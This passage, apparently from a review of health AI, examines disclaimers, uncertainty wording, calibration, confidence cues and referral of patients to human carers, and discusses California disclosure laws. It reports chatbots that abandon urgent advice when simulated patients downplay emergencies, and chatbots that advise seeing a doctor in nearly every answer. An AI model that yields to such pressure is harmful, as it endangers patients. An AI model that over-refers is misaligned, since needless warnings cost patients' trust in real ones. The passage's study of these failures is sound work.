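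Surprisingly, the simplest measure did best, but the result is fragile because the researchers tested this ratio 12 times across the two tasks, and one p-value of 0.04 is not unusual among that many tests. The groups' final accuracy on the logic questions also didn't differ significantly. Participants had answered only 36% of these questions correctly on their own, so those who rejected wrong advice often went back to a wrong answer.

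The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. There the researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and settles on 400 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. With the disclaimer, 21% of people fully adopted a bad estimate, compared with 32% without it. Fewer people may also have fully adopted a good estimate (39% compared with 47%), but that difference could be due to chance.

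The results may differ because people can reread an argument when a disclaimer tells them to verify it, but have only a photograph of a jar to check an estimate against. A patient wondering about her calf is probably closer to the second situation.

Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it over longer use. A review by Blanchard and colleagues concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those it covers. In one experiment cited in the review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another cited study, countermeasures focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific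 false claims.

Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice on finance, health and AI, and varied the disclaimer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the disclaimer's reported influence averaged 3.23 when it was in small type at the end, 3.40 in bold at the end, 3.26 in a banner at the top, and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The effect of placement was not significant.

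Todkar also reports signs of "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a notice that is always in the same place. The evidence is that, for paragraphs about AI, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 on average with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 can't support that claim. The measure itself is also doubtful, because people who had not seen a disclaimer still reported that it moderately influenced them.

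One participant told Todkar that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. Disclaimers could have the same effect on other users, since people often trust someone who admits a weakness. But this is one comment from a small exploratory study that measured trust but didn't test whether people accepted wrong advice.

Some chatbots have largely stopped putting medical disclaimers in their answers. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models with medical questions and images, and searched the replies for disclaimers such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. The share of medical questions answered with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. The search covered only the text of the replies, so it would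 miss a permanent notice elsewhere on the screen. General warnings seem to achieve little, so the decline may have done less harm than one would expect from these figures, but patients have also lost a prompt to see a doctor.

### California's disclosure laws

Two California laws deal with what patients learn about the source of advice. AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. As enacted, it requires them to tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must come at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

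These rules make the notice hard to miss, but a patient can know that AI wrote a message without knowing what might be wrong with it. The law does not require the clinic to tell her, for example, that the software has no information about her breathlessness. The instructions for reaching a human may be more useful, because they give a worried patient something to do. The exemption for reviewed messages is based on the assumption that reviewers catch the errors, but the physicians in the experiments described earlier often did not. The law also does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that she uses on her own.

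AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits the developers and operators of an AI system from implying, through terms, letters or phrases in advertising or in the system itself, that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. For example, a company could not present its chatbot as a doctor.

This removes one reason for patients to overestimate the assistant, though perhaps not a large one, since the "doctor" label had little effect overall in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues. Similarly, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable, as Blanchard and colleagues note. These rules help people recognize what kind of source they are dealing with, but don't help a patient judge a particular answer.

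### A list of what the assistant cannot assess

The stroke patient's tablet could display a notice that its feedback may be inaccurate. She might then doubt the ticks for her hand, which are reliable, and still assume that they apply to her back. A better notice would be that the tablet tracks only her hand and can't detect whether she is leaning. She would then know to check her posture herself, perhaps with a mirror.

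Some experimental evidence supports this kind of statement. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and others in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. The review calls this approach promising but notes that the evidence is limited.

A list of limits helps only if users can recognise when one applies. The patient knows that the tablet isn't monitoring her back. But a notice that a skin app is unreliable for unusual moles would be of little use to someone who doesn't know which moles are unusual. The designer would need to describe the limit by something the user can see, such as a mole's location under a nail or on the sole of the foot, if the app handled those moles badly.

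Statements of limitations can also be too long. A manufacturer worried about liability may list 40 limitations, and a patient who wants to start her exercises may skip them all. The designer could instead show each limitation when it matters. For example, when the patient selects an exercise in which people often lean, the tablet could display a reminder that it doesn't track her back. This would not help with limitations that nobody has discovered yet, such as software that works badly for a particular group of patients.

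### Uncertain wording

A language model can express doubt in the answer itself, where the user is already reading. Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up, using different phrases to introduce the answer. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time after the more neutral "I would answer it's".

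These people had little to go on except the phrase, so their response to it isn't surprising. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested uncertain wording in a more realistic medical task. Their 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any sources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The answers were adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

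For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt. One group saw first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
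| AI without expressions of doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the overall figures are not exact averages of the other two. Doubt expressed in the first person significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no expression of doubt, but impersonal doubt did not. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from questions the AI got wrong, and accuracy did not fall on those it got right.

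But people with the AI still did much worse on those questions than people without it. The group without AI also did slightly better overall than the group whose AI expressed doubt in the first person, and took less time per question than people who saw the AI's plain answers. This comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it was wrong half of the time and people without it searched the internet for 93% of their answers.

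Kim and colleagues assigned the expressions of doubt at random. The AI was as likely to sound unsure when it was right as when it was wrong, so its wording could not show people which answers to reject. The expressions of doubt seem to have helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

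The effect may also have spread to answers in which the AI expressed no doubt. When the AI was wrong but sounded sure, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw it express doubt. People in the first-person group were less willing to use the system again. They may have concluded that the AI was generally unreliable, which was true in this experiment but would be wrong about a better assistant.

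Within the first-person group, doubt lowered accuracy by about 4 points on questions the AI got right and raised it by about 8 points on questions it got wrong. At these rates, adding doubt at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. With the impersonal wording, accuracy fell by 12 points and rose by 15, so the threshold would be about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the differences are uncertain. An assistant that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should do better, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' expressions of certainty and doubt matched their accuracy poorly. Newer models may have improved.

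Users also have to interpret the doubt correctly. Of the 186 people who saw uncertain wording, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few gave other reasons for the wording, such as avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who notices "I'm not sure" but takes it for legal caution has no reason to doubt the answer.

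Naming the source of the doubt might prevent this. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scheme for grading language models' medical answers, gives only 2 out of 5 for a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor". An answer gets 3 for identifying missing information, such as a chest X-ray. To get 5, it must separate what is established from what is only possible and, where relevant, suggest a suitable next step.

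By that standard, the stroke patient's chatbot should tell her that a swollen calf with breathlessness can mean a blood clot, that it can't rule one out without an examination and tests, and that she needs urgent care. She could then see how the uncertainty affects her and what to do about it. The rubric is used to grade only the text, though, so higher marks aren't evidence that patients respond better to an answer.

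### A percentage beside the answer

Numbers can show finer differences in confidence than words can. They help only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers marked 90% confident are right about 90% of the time.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, marks every answer as 90% confident, and gets only 70 right. A clinician who is right 80% of the time on her own sees its answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 38 cases, and she will be right in 24 of those. But if the assistant were 90% accurate, they would disagree in only 26 cases, and the assistant would be right in 18 of them. If she believes the display, she will therefore accept the assistant's answer whenever they disagree, and end up with 70 right answers instead of the 80 she would have got alone.

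The clinician in this example reads the number, understands it and applies it sensibly. She over-relies on the assistant because the number is wrong.

A common measure of miscalibration groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gaps:

Expected calibration error = sum over all levels of (share of answers at that level × |stated confidence − actual accuracy|)

In the example, every answer has the same stated confidence, so the error is |90 − 70| = 20 percentage points. The developer could reduce it to zero by displaying 70% instead. The clinician would then know to usually favour her own judgement, but she still couldn't tell which 30 answers were wrong.

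Stated confidence helps clinicians choose which answers to check only if it varies with the risk of error. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers. It marks 50 as 88% confident and gets 44 of them right, and marks the other 50 as 52% confident and gets 26 right. The assistant is perfectly calibrated, and 24 of its 30 errors are in the half marked 52%, so a clinician with time to check only 50 answers would know to check that half.

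An assistant can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for some patients. The invented assistant was right in 96% of all cases but only 60% of unusual ones. If it displayed 96% confidence every time, it would be well calibrated overall, but its confidence would be 36 points too high for the patients who most needed a warning.

A trustworthy confidence score is hard to get from a language model. The model calculates a probability for each word it writes, but this measures how predictable the word is in that sentence, not whether the claim is true. A model may give a low probability to "swelling" only because "puffiness" would have fitted equally well. Kim and colleagues say that these probabilities may not match what users mean by uncertainty, and that language models are often overconfident.

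The experiment by Bo and colleagues used word probabilities of this kind to highlight words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. The researchers told participants that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not how they had worked this out.

Participants rated the highlighted advice as significantly less accurate and less helpful than the unaltered advice. On the logic questions, their confidence also rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. They may have assumed that the colours showed which claims were false and that unmarked text was reliable.

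Even accurate numbers can mislead people who find probabilities difficult, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which experts misread them too. But they also describe an experiment by Bansal and others in which people performed better when shown an AI's numerical confidence, and another, on house prices, in which a chart of the AI's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically. The evidence from health care is less encouraging, since lay people in the melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues still did worse when the AI was wrong, even though they could see its confidence.

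### A warning on one case

The most specific measure is to flag a particular answer as doubtful. The group that had found automation bias among AI-trained physicians in Pakistan tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians, also trained in using language models, worked through six written cases and could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

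One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it could be wrong. The second, below it, was an accuracy rating for the recommendation, with a traffic light. The researchers asked three language models how confident they were in the recommendation and averaged the answers to produce this rating. The trial's registration names the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was evaluating a recommendation from its own model family.

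The light was red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. The panel kept a standard safety warning even when the light was green.

Physicians who saw the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The score averages all six cases, three with sound advice and three with flawed advice. If the cues had no effect on the cases with sound advice, the gain on the flawed cases would be about 15 points. If a red or orange light made physicians doubt some of the sound advice, their scores on those cases would have fallen, and the gain on the flawed cases would have been more than 15 points.

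The trial can't show which cue was responsible, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it works like a general warning and mainly affects how often physicians follow the advice. The traffic light varies by case, so it could help them choose which advice to reject. A hospital can display a benchmark figure with little effort, but it would have to run three models on every recommendation to produce the light. Separating the effects would have required two more groups, one with only the benchmark figure and one with only the light.

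In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, random expressions of doubt improved people's accuracy, so a traffic light might also work simply by making physicians look again. Even a group with only the light could not rule this out. A further group with random colours would show whether the information in the light made a difference.

The benchmark figure could also backfire, because a physician who sees "96% accurate" at the top of the panel may become less inclined to check.

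Inserted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. The researchers altered the recommendations to make them wrong, so a model that knew the right diagnosis could spot the change. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, perhaps because the case description is misleading or a rare disease looks like a common one, the other models may make the same mistake for the same reason. All three could then be fully confident in a wrong diagnosis, and the physician would see a green light.

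To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to collect the models' natural errors and count how many turn the light red, and also count how many right recommendations do. Suppose an assistant is right in 95 of 100 cases, and the light turns red for four of its five errors and for 19 of its right answers. Only 4 of the 23 red lights would mark a real error. A physician who checked every red light would find four of the five errors, but after several false alarms in a row she might start to treat red as orange.

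A red light also leaves the physician to find the right answer. She may be able to do so by looking at the case again, but a patient at home usually can't, so the designer may do better to have the assistant pass such cases to a clinician.

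## Referral to a human carer

Referral passes a doubtful case to someone who can examine the patient. It works only if the system flags the case as needing a person and someone is available to take it.

Designers use the word for arrangements that ask very different amounts of the patient and the staff:

- Advice to see someone: the chatbot tells the stroke patient to have her swollen calf checked today, and she arranges everything herself.
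- An offered contact: the chatbot shows a button that calls a nurse, and she decides whether to press it.
- An automatic handover: the system sends her case and record to a nurse, who calls her.
- Routine human review: a clinician looks at every case, whether or not the software has signalled any doubt.

*Distribution of Responsibility During the Usage of AI-Based Exoskeletons* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2024) describes routine review in AiBle, a project to build an arm exoskeleton for stroke patients. The AI suggests whether to change the exercises or their difficulty. The therapist sees the suggestion and the sensor data, asks how the patient feels, and makes the final decision with the patient's approval. This doesn't depend on the software detecting its own errors, but it takes a therapist's time for every decision.

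### Where a referral can fail

If the stroke patient tells a chatbot about her calf, a complete referral has six steps.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | She mentions that she is breathless, and the system recognises a warning sign | She doesn't mention it, or the system misses it |
| Decision | The system classes the case as an emergency | It underestimates the risk, or gives way when she plays it down |
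| Message | The chatbot tells her to get emergency care now | The instruction is vague or buried in other advice |
| Transfer | Her record reaches the emergency department | It gets lost, or arrives without the breathlessness |
| Human response | A clinician reads it and examines her | Nobody is available, or the clinician just accepts the software's view |
| Report back | The clinician records the outcome, and the system keeps the case open until then | The tablet offers her the next exercise as if nothing had happened |

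In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) found several of these failures in three health chatbots deployed on WhatsApp in Kenya, South Africa and India. A language model played the patients in more than 5,000 conversational turns. The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first, but stopped treating it as one when the simulated patient downplayed it. One simulated patient, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this could be normal.

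In Kenya, the chatbot initially kept to its urgent advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios, but it did so in all 9 after changes to the instructions and the surrounding software. A South African case improved less. The revised chatbot refused seven times to tell a parent that a child with suspected meningitis could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than "clinic or pharmacy soon".

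Some failures came from the software around the language model. When the Kenyan chatbot sent a case for clinical review, it also ended the session and returned the user to the main menu. One simulated user then mentioned voices telling her to harm her baby, and her message went to the menu instead of the chatbot or a person. In another case, the session closed when the user replied politely to an urgent warning about her blood pressure. The list of emergencies the software used to route cases also left out pregnancy, so some emergencies went to a slower service.

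The repaired system records the concern, notifies the clinical team, puts the conversation in a queue for a human operator, and keeps the concern open when the chatbot resumes. It also can't close a session while an urgent concern is unresolved. Better instructions to the language model had not fixed the earlier faults, so a developer who tests only the chatbot's wording could miss them.

The improvement is hard to quantify because the scenarios changed between rounds, and the same language model played the patients and judged the conversations. Two authors work for UserTrace, which developed the testing framework, and others work for the organisations behind the chatbots. The paper also doesn't report whether or how quickly clinicians responded to a handover.

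### When to refer

A simple rule for the decision step is to refer when the expected harm of keeping the case exceeds the cost of passing it on:

Refer when p × H > C

The assistant should refer a case to a human carer when p, the probability that the assistant is wrong, is at least C ÷ H. C is the burden of a referral, including staff time, travel and worry, and H is the harm an error would do. If C is 5 and H is 100, the assistant should refer cases where its risk of error is 5% or more and keep the rest.

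Suppose an error does 100 units of harm and a referral does 5. If the assistant estimates its risk of error at 2% when the true risk is 10%, it calculates an expected harm of 2 and keeps the case, although the true expected harm is 10. Over 100 such cases, it would make about 10 errors, with a total harm of 1,000, compared with 500 if it had referred them all. The rule is sound, but the assistant's overconfidence leads it to keep cases it should refer.

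The threshold for referral should also vary with the harm a mistake would cause. If a missed clot has a harm of 1,000 and a badly chosen stretch a harm of 10, the thresholds are 0.5% and 50%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the overconfident assistant would refer the patient with the possible clot even though it estimates the risk at 2%. Designers can also have the assistant refer everyone who reports certain symptoms, whatever its estimate. Mittal and colleagues were working on fixed rules of this kind for the most dangerous warning signs.

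The rule so far assumes that the clinician is always right. If the clinician's own probability of error in the case is q, referral prevents less harm:

Refer when (p − q) × H > C

With q at 4%, the threshold rises from 5% to 9%. If the clinician approves whatever the assistant recommends, q equals p and the left side is zero, so the referral costs 5 and prevents nothing.

### More referrals than appointments

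The rule treats each case separately, but a service has a limited number of appointments. Suppose an assistant refers 150 patients a week to a clinic that can see 60. If every patient waits their turn, the queue grows by 90 a week, and after four weeks it holds six weeks of appointments.

Suppose the assistant has a 40% risk of error in 30 of the 150 cases, a 20% risk in another 30, and an 8% risk in the remaining 90. All are above the 5% threshold, and together they contain about 25 errors. A clinic that saw 60 of these patients at random would encounter about 10 of the errors, while one that saw the riskiest 60 first would encounter about 18.

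The shortage also means that giving one patient an appointment takes it away from another whose expected harm is 8, so each referral effectively carries a loss of at least 8 instead of 5. The clinic could raise the threshold to match, but someone has to decide what happens to the other 90 patients, among whom about 7 errors remain. The clinic could offer them a phone call, a later appointment or clear instructions on when to seek urgent care, but it shouldn't tell them that a clinician will be in touch if nobody will.

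Emergencies need a separate route, because a patient with a possible clot can't wait in this queue. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe a similar division for patients on the blood thinner warfarin, with immediate alerts for critical test results and a scheduled review for borderline ones. They offer it as an illustration and have no data on how well it works.

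### Systems that pass on uncertain cases

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases in which it is confident enough, and passing the rest to a person is called deferral. How well this works can be judged by the share of cases the model keeps and its error rate on them. The assistant described earlier, which marked half of its answers as 88% confident and half as 52%, could keep the first half and refer the second. Its error rate would fall from 30% overall to 12% in the cases it kept.

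The stroke assessment system developed by Ahmed and Rikakis is meant to refer ambiguous cases for review. Their paper mentions sending "the ambiguous 14–18% of cases" to review, but that range matches how often the two physiotherapists disagreed about tasks and movement phases, so it is probably not a measured referral rate. The paper also doesn't report accuracy separately for the exercises the system would keep and those it would refer.

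Their timings show why deferral is attractive. Clinicians took an average of 2.5 minutes to review one of the system's assessments, and physiotherapists took 2.7 minutes to score a recording themselves. Reviewing 100 assessments instead of scoring the recordings would therefore save only about 20 minutes. If clinicians reviewed just 16 of them, they would spend 40 minutes instead of 270, but nobody would check the other 84, so most of the saving depends on the system choosing the right 16.

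The Indian chatbot in the study by Mittal and colleagues uses missing information as a simpler trigger for referral. It screens people for an eight-week, self-guided lung rehabilitation programme. After up to three clarifying questions, it enrols them, excludes them or refers them to a clinician. It should refer anyone whose chest pain is still unexplained, or who doesn't know the dose or purpose of a medicine. Missing information is easier to recognise than a probability of error, and a patient can understand why it matters.

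Two physiotherapists had decided in advance what should happen in each of 43 test cases. After one round of changes, the chatbot's accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, and the number of people it wrongly enrolled fell from four to none. But the developers had based the changes on failures in the same set of cases, so the chatbot could still make errors with new patients. One version handled English well but missed important phrases in Hindi or a mix of Hindi and English, such as "sirf ek hafte se" (only for a week).

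### Do chatbots send emergencies to care?

General-purpose chatbots mostly refer people by advising them to see someone. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as race, sex and what relatives said, which produced 960 responses. In each response, the tool had to choose among monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

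The tool recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies, but those responses covered only two scenarios. It underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. It made no such errors in a further test of 128 responses covering strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies. The 52% therefore mainly reflects the asthma scenario and is a poor estimate of how often the tool would miss emergencies in general.

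The asthma failure is still serious. In one response, the tool identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but wrongly treated the attack as less than an emergency. Asking the patient for more information would not have helped, because the error was in how the tool interpreted evidence it already had.

Requiring models to answer with one of four letters may also have affected the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes two attempts to check this. In the first, five leading models were 6.4 points more accurate when the questions resembled ordinary patients' messages, and they handled diabetic ketoacidosis correctly every time. In the second, a closer replication, free-text answers did slightly worse, and the best results came from natural messages with a forced choice.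 The format evidently matters, but removing the forced choice doesn't reliably improve the results.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

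A model can miss fewer urgent cases by referring more people. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 patient messages, some of which lacked the facts needed to choose a level of care. With a short instruction to be safe and clear, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the cases that needed it, but it also recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases where it should have asked a question or suggested self-care. Gemini Pro made unnecessary referrals in only 14.6% of those cases, but missed 37.3% of the urgent ones.

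Asking a question first could reduce both errors, because the answer may show whether a case is safe or urgent. But when more information was needed, the 11 models asked for it only 33.5% of the time on average. Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help write the cases and classify the models' answers, and a length limit may have cut some answers short, so small differences between models mean little.

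The share of emergencies in a test also affects how good a chatbot looks. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy, but half of its cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of emergencies and wrongly sends 10% of other people to hospital. If half of its users have an emergency, nine in ten of the people it sends to hospital need to go. If only 2% do, about one in six of the people it sends needs to go, and the other five may trust the next warning less.

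### Do people follow the advice?

Many people don't intend to follow a chatbot's advice to get emergency care. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compares a questionnaire-based triage tool with a newer one that uses conversation with a language model. Among users told to go to an emergency room, 10.5% of questionnaire users and 23.7% of conversational users said they would. Among those told to call an ambulance, the figures were 4.9% and 11.5%. By contrast, 85.4% of conversational users who got self-care advice planned to follow it.

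The difference between the tools may not be real, because 31.2% of conversational users answered the survey and only 5.9% of the others did. But both groups were much less willing to follow emergency advice than self-care advice. If a chatbot correctly told 90 of 100 people with emergencies to go to hospital and 23.7% of them followed the advice, only about 21 would go because of it. Others might go anyway or see a doctor elsewhere.

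Older tools have done better overall. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* found that, in the few studies available, 57% to 67.5% of people followed the advice. The highest figure was for NHS 111 Online, a British service, but 88% of people followed the advice from its telephone version. The people who phoned may have differed from those who went online, so the human voice may not explain the gap. Users seem less likely to follow advice that contradicts their own plans. In *A multinational survey of patient utilization*, only 27.9% said they would follow such advice.

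Most of these figures describe what people intend to do. Someone who says she will go to hospital may change her mind when she can't find a babysitter. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes the same weakness in research on newer chatbots.

Frequent referral may teach people to ignore it. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 questions from real patients to four chatbots. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms got worse, although a third of the questions could initially have been dealt with online. The advice was more urgent for more urgent questions, but a patient who reads "see a doctor" under every answer has to notice a change in wording to know when the advice matters.

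The scoping review gives some support to this objection. People told to call an ambulance or go to hospital often wanted a family doctor or self-care instead, and many considered the advice overcautious. This shows that they doubted the advice, but not that they did so because of earlier false alarms. Researchers would have to follow the same users through many referrals to show that. In the meantime, a chatbot can make its urgent advice stand out by omitting routine referrals when self-care is enough and giving the specific reason for a referral when self-care isn't enough.

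### Pain, falls and lack of progress

A patient may interact with a rehabilitation assistant every day for months, which gives the assistant more chances to detect a problem than a chatbot has in one conversation. Little evidence exists on when such systems should alert someone, but a reasonable scheme would respond according to the type of event.

| Event | How the system could learn of it | Possible response |
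|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, or a swollen calf with breathlessness | The patient reports it | Stop and direct her to emergency care |
| New shoulder pain | It asks after each session | Stop that exercise and send the therapist a message |
| A fall | A sensor, or no reply to a question | Ask if she is hurt, and call for help if she doesn't answer |
| No progress for several weeks | Scores and the therapist's own tests | Ask the therapist to review the programme |

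A camera can't detect pain directly, so a system that only tracks movement may encourage a patient to continue an exercise that hurts. The system needs to ask about pain and distinguish tired muscles from a new or sharp pain. Some patients will still play down their pain because they want to finish the session, much like the simulated users in Kenya.

Lack of progress is the hardest reason for referral to detect. If a tablet keeps giving a stroke patient ticks for exercises she does while leaning, an alert based on those ticks will never go off. The error that makes her over-trust the tablet also stops it from referring her. A therapist could catch the problem by watching one video of her exercises every two weeks, whatever her scores.

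The system also has to alert the right person. Borenstein and colleagues (IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, 2018) surveyed 97 parents about who should get the first warning if a child in a robotic exoskeleton was in a risky situation. About 48% chose themselves, 41% the child, 7% the other parent, 2% another relative or friend, and 2% a doctor or other healthcare provider. For their own warning, 46% preferred a call or text message, 30% a sound from the robot, and 16% a visual signal, while 8% wanted the healthcare provider to tell them.

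To warn the child, 34% of parents preferred a visual signal and 32% a sound, while smaller groups wanted the device to vibrate, slow down or stop. The researchers suggest letting parents adjust the warnings. Some of these choices should depend on how much time there is. A child about to step off a kerb needs the warning immediately, and a text message to a parent in another room would come too late. A pattern of near-falls over a month is more useful to a therapist, though hardly any parents would alert a clinician first. The survey's doubtful sample is another reason not to base a fixed design on these percentages.

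### Crisis referral under the law

Some laws now require chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. As enacted, it requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include showing users who express suicidal thoughts a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many notices they issued. New York similarly requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

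SB 243 only requires the operator to offer a contact, so the user still has to make the call. This respects people who don't want a stranger to contact them, but it leaves the hardest step to someone in distress. AB 3030's duty to tell patients how to reach a human has the same limit. The annual count of notices won't show how many people the system missed or how many called the hotline. An operator could also raise the count by showing the notice more often to people who don't need it.

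The trigger for referral can be unreliable, as it was for ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, though the tool may not count as a companion chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only 4 of them. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on whether he is safe, to the same description, it appeared in none.

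Comments from family or friends can also affect a tool's recommendations. In cases where two levels of urgency were reasonable, reassuring comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all changes were towards less urgent care, though most stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

### When the human is absent or agrees too easily

A chatbot can cause harm by promising contact with a human. If it tells the stroke patient that a nurse will call, she may wait at home and be worse off than if it had told her to go to hospital. A safer message would say that a nurse will call before three o'clock, and that she should call an ambulance if nobody has called by then or if she becomes more breathless. The service then needs someone responsible for the queue and a way to detect late calls.

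A human who does respond may simply approve the software's conclusion, as many reviewers in the earlier experiments did. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about therapists who become used to trusting an exoskeleton's feedback. The design of the handover could make this less likely. A note reading "probable muscle strain, please confirm" encourages the nurse to agree. A better note would quote the patient, list her symptoms and recent stroke, and state that the system could not rule out a clot. The nurse could then form a view before opening the assistant's suggestion, though the evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance is mixed.

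A hospital can test its reviewers by including some cases with known errors and counting how many they correct. If they correct almost none, the review provides little protection.

### Where carers are scarce

Advice to see a doctor is of little use to someone who can't reach or afford one. Many users of the Indian chatbot had no money for private care or lived where lung rehabilitation wasn't available. If a referral means a day's travel and lost wages, its cost in the rule might be 30 instead of 5, which would raise the threshold from 5% to 30%. The assistant would then keep many cases that it would refer in a city. This could be the best choice available, but patients in those places would be exposed to more of the assistant's errors.

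A clot is just as dangerous when the hospital is far away, so the difficulty of travel should affect the practical advice but not the assessment of urgency. ChatGPT Health's recommendations did not change significantly when patients mentioned problems with insurance, transport or work, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. The revised Kenyan chatbot responded well when a pregnant user with bleeding said that her partner wouldn't be home for a couple of hours. It kept to its advice and suggested asking a neighbour or relative, or taking a taxi.

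Health services can also use AI to support the carers they have. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2025 trial with 103 groups of patients, each treated by a clinical officer, a health worker who provides much of the care that a doctor would elsewhere. The language model cost an average of four US cents per patient. Many poor clinics could afford that, but the trial in Kenyan clinics that Ranji described found no effect on treatment failure. This support also wouldn't help the stroke patient if the nearest clinic had no scanner. She would still need transport to a hospital, though a chatbot can at least tell her which one to go to.
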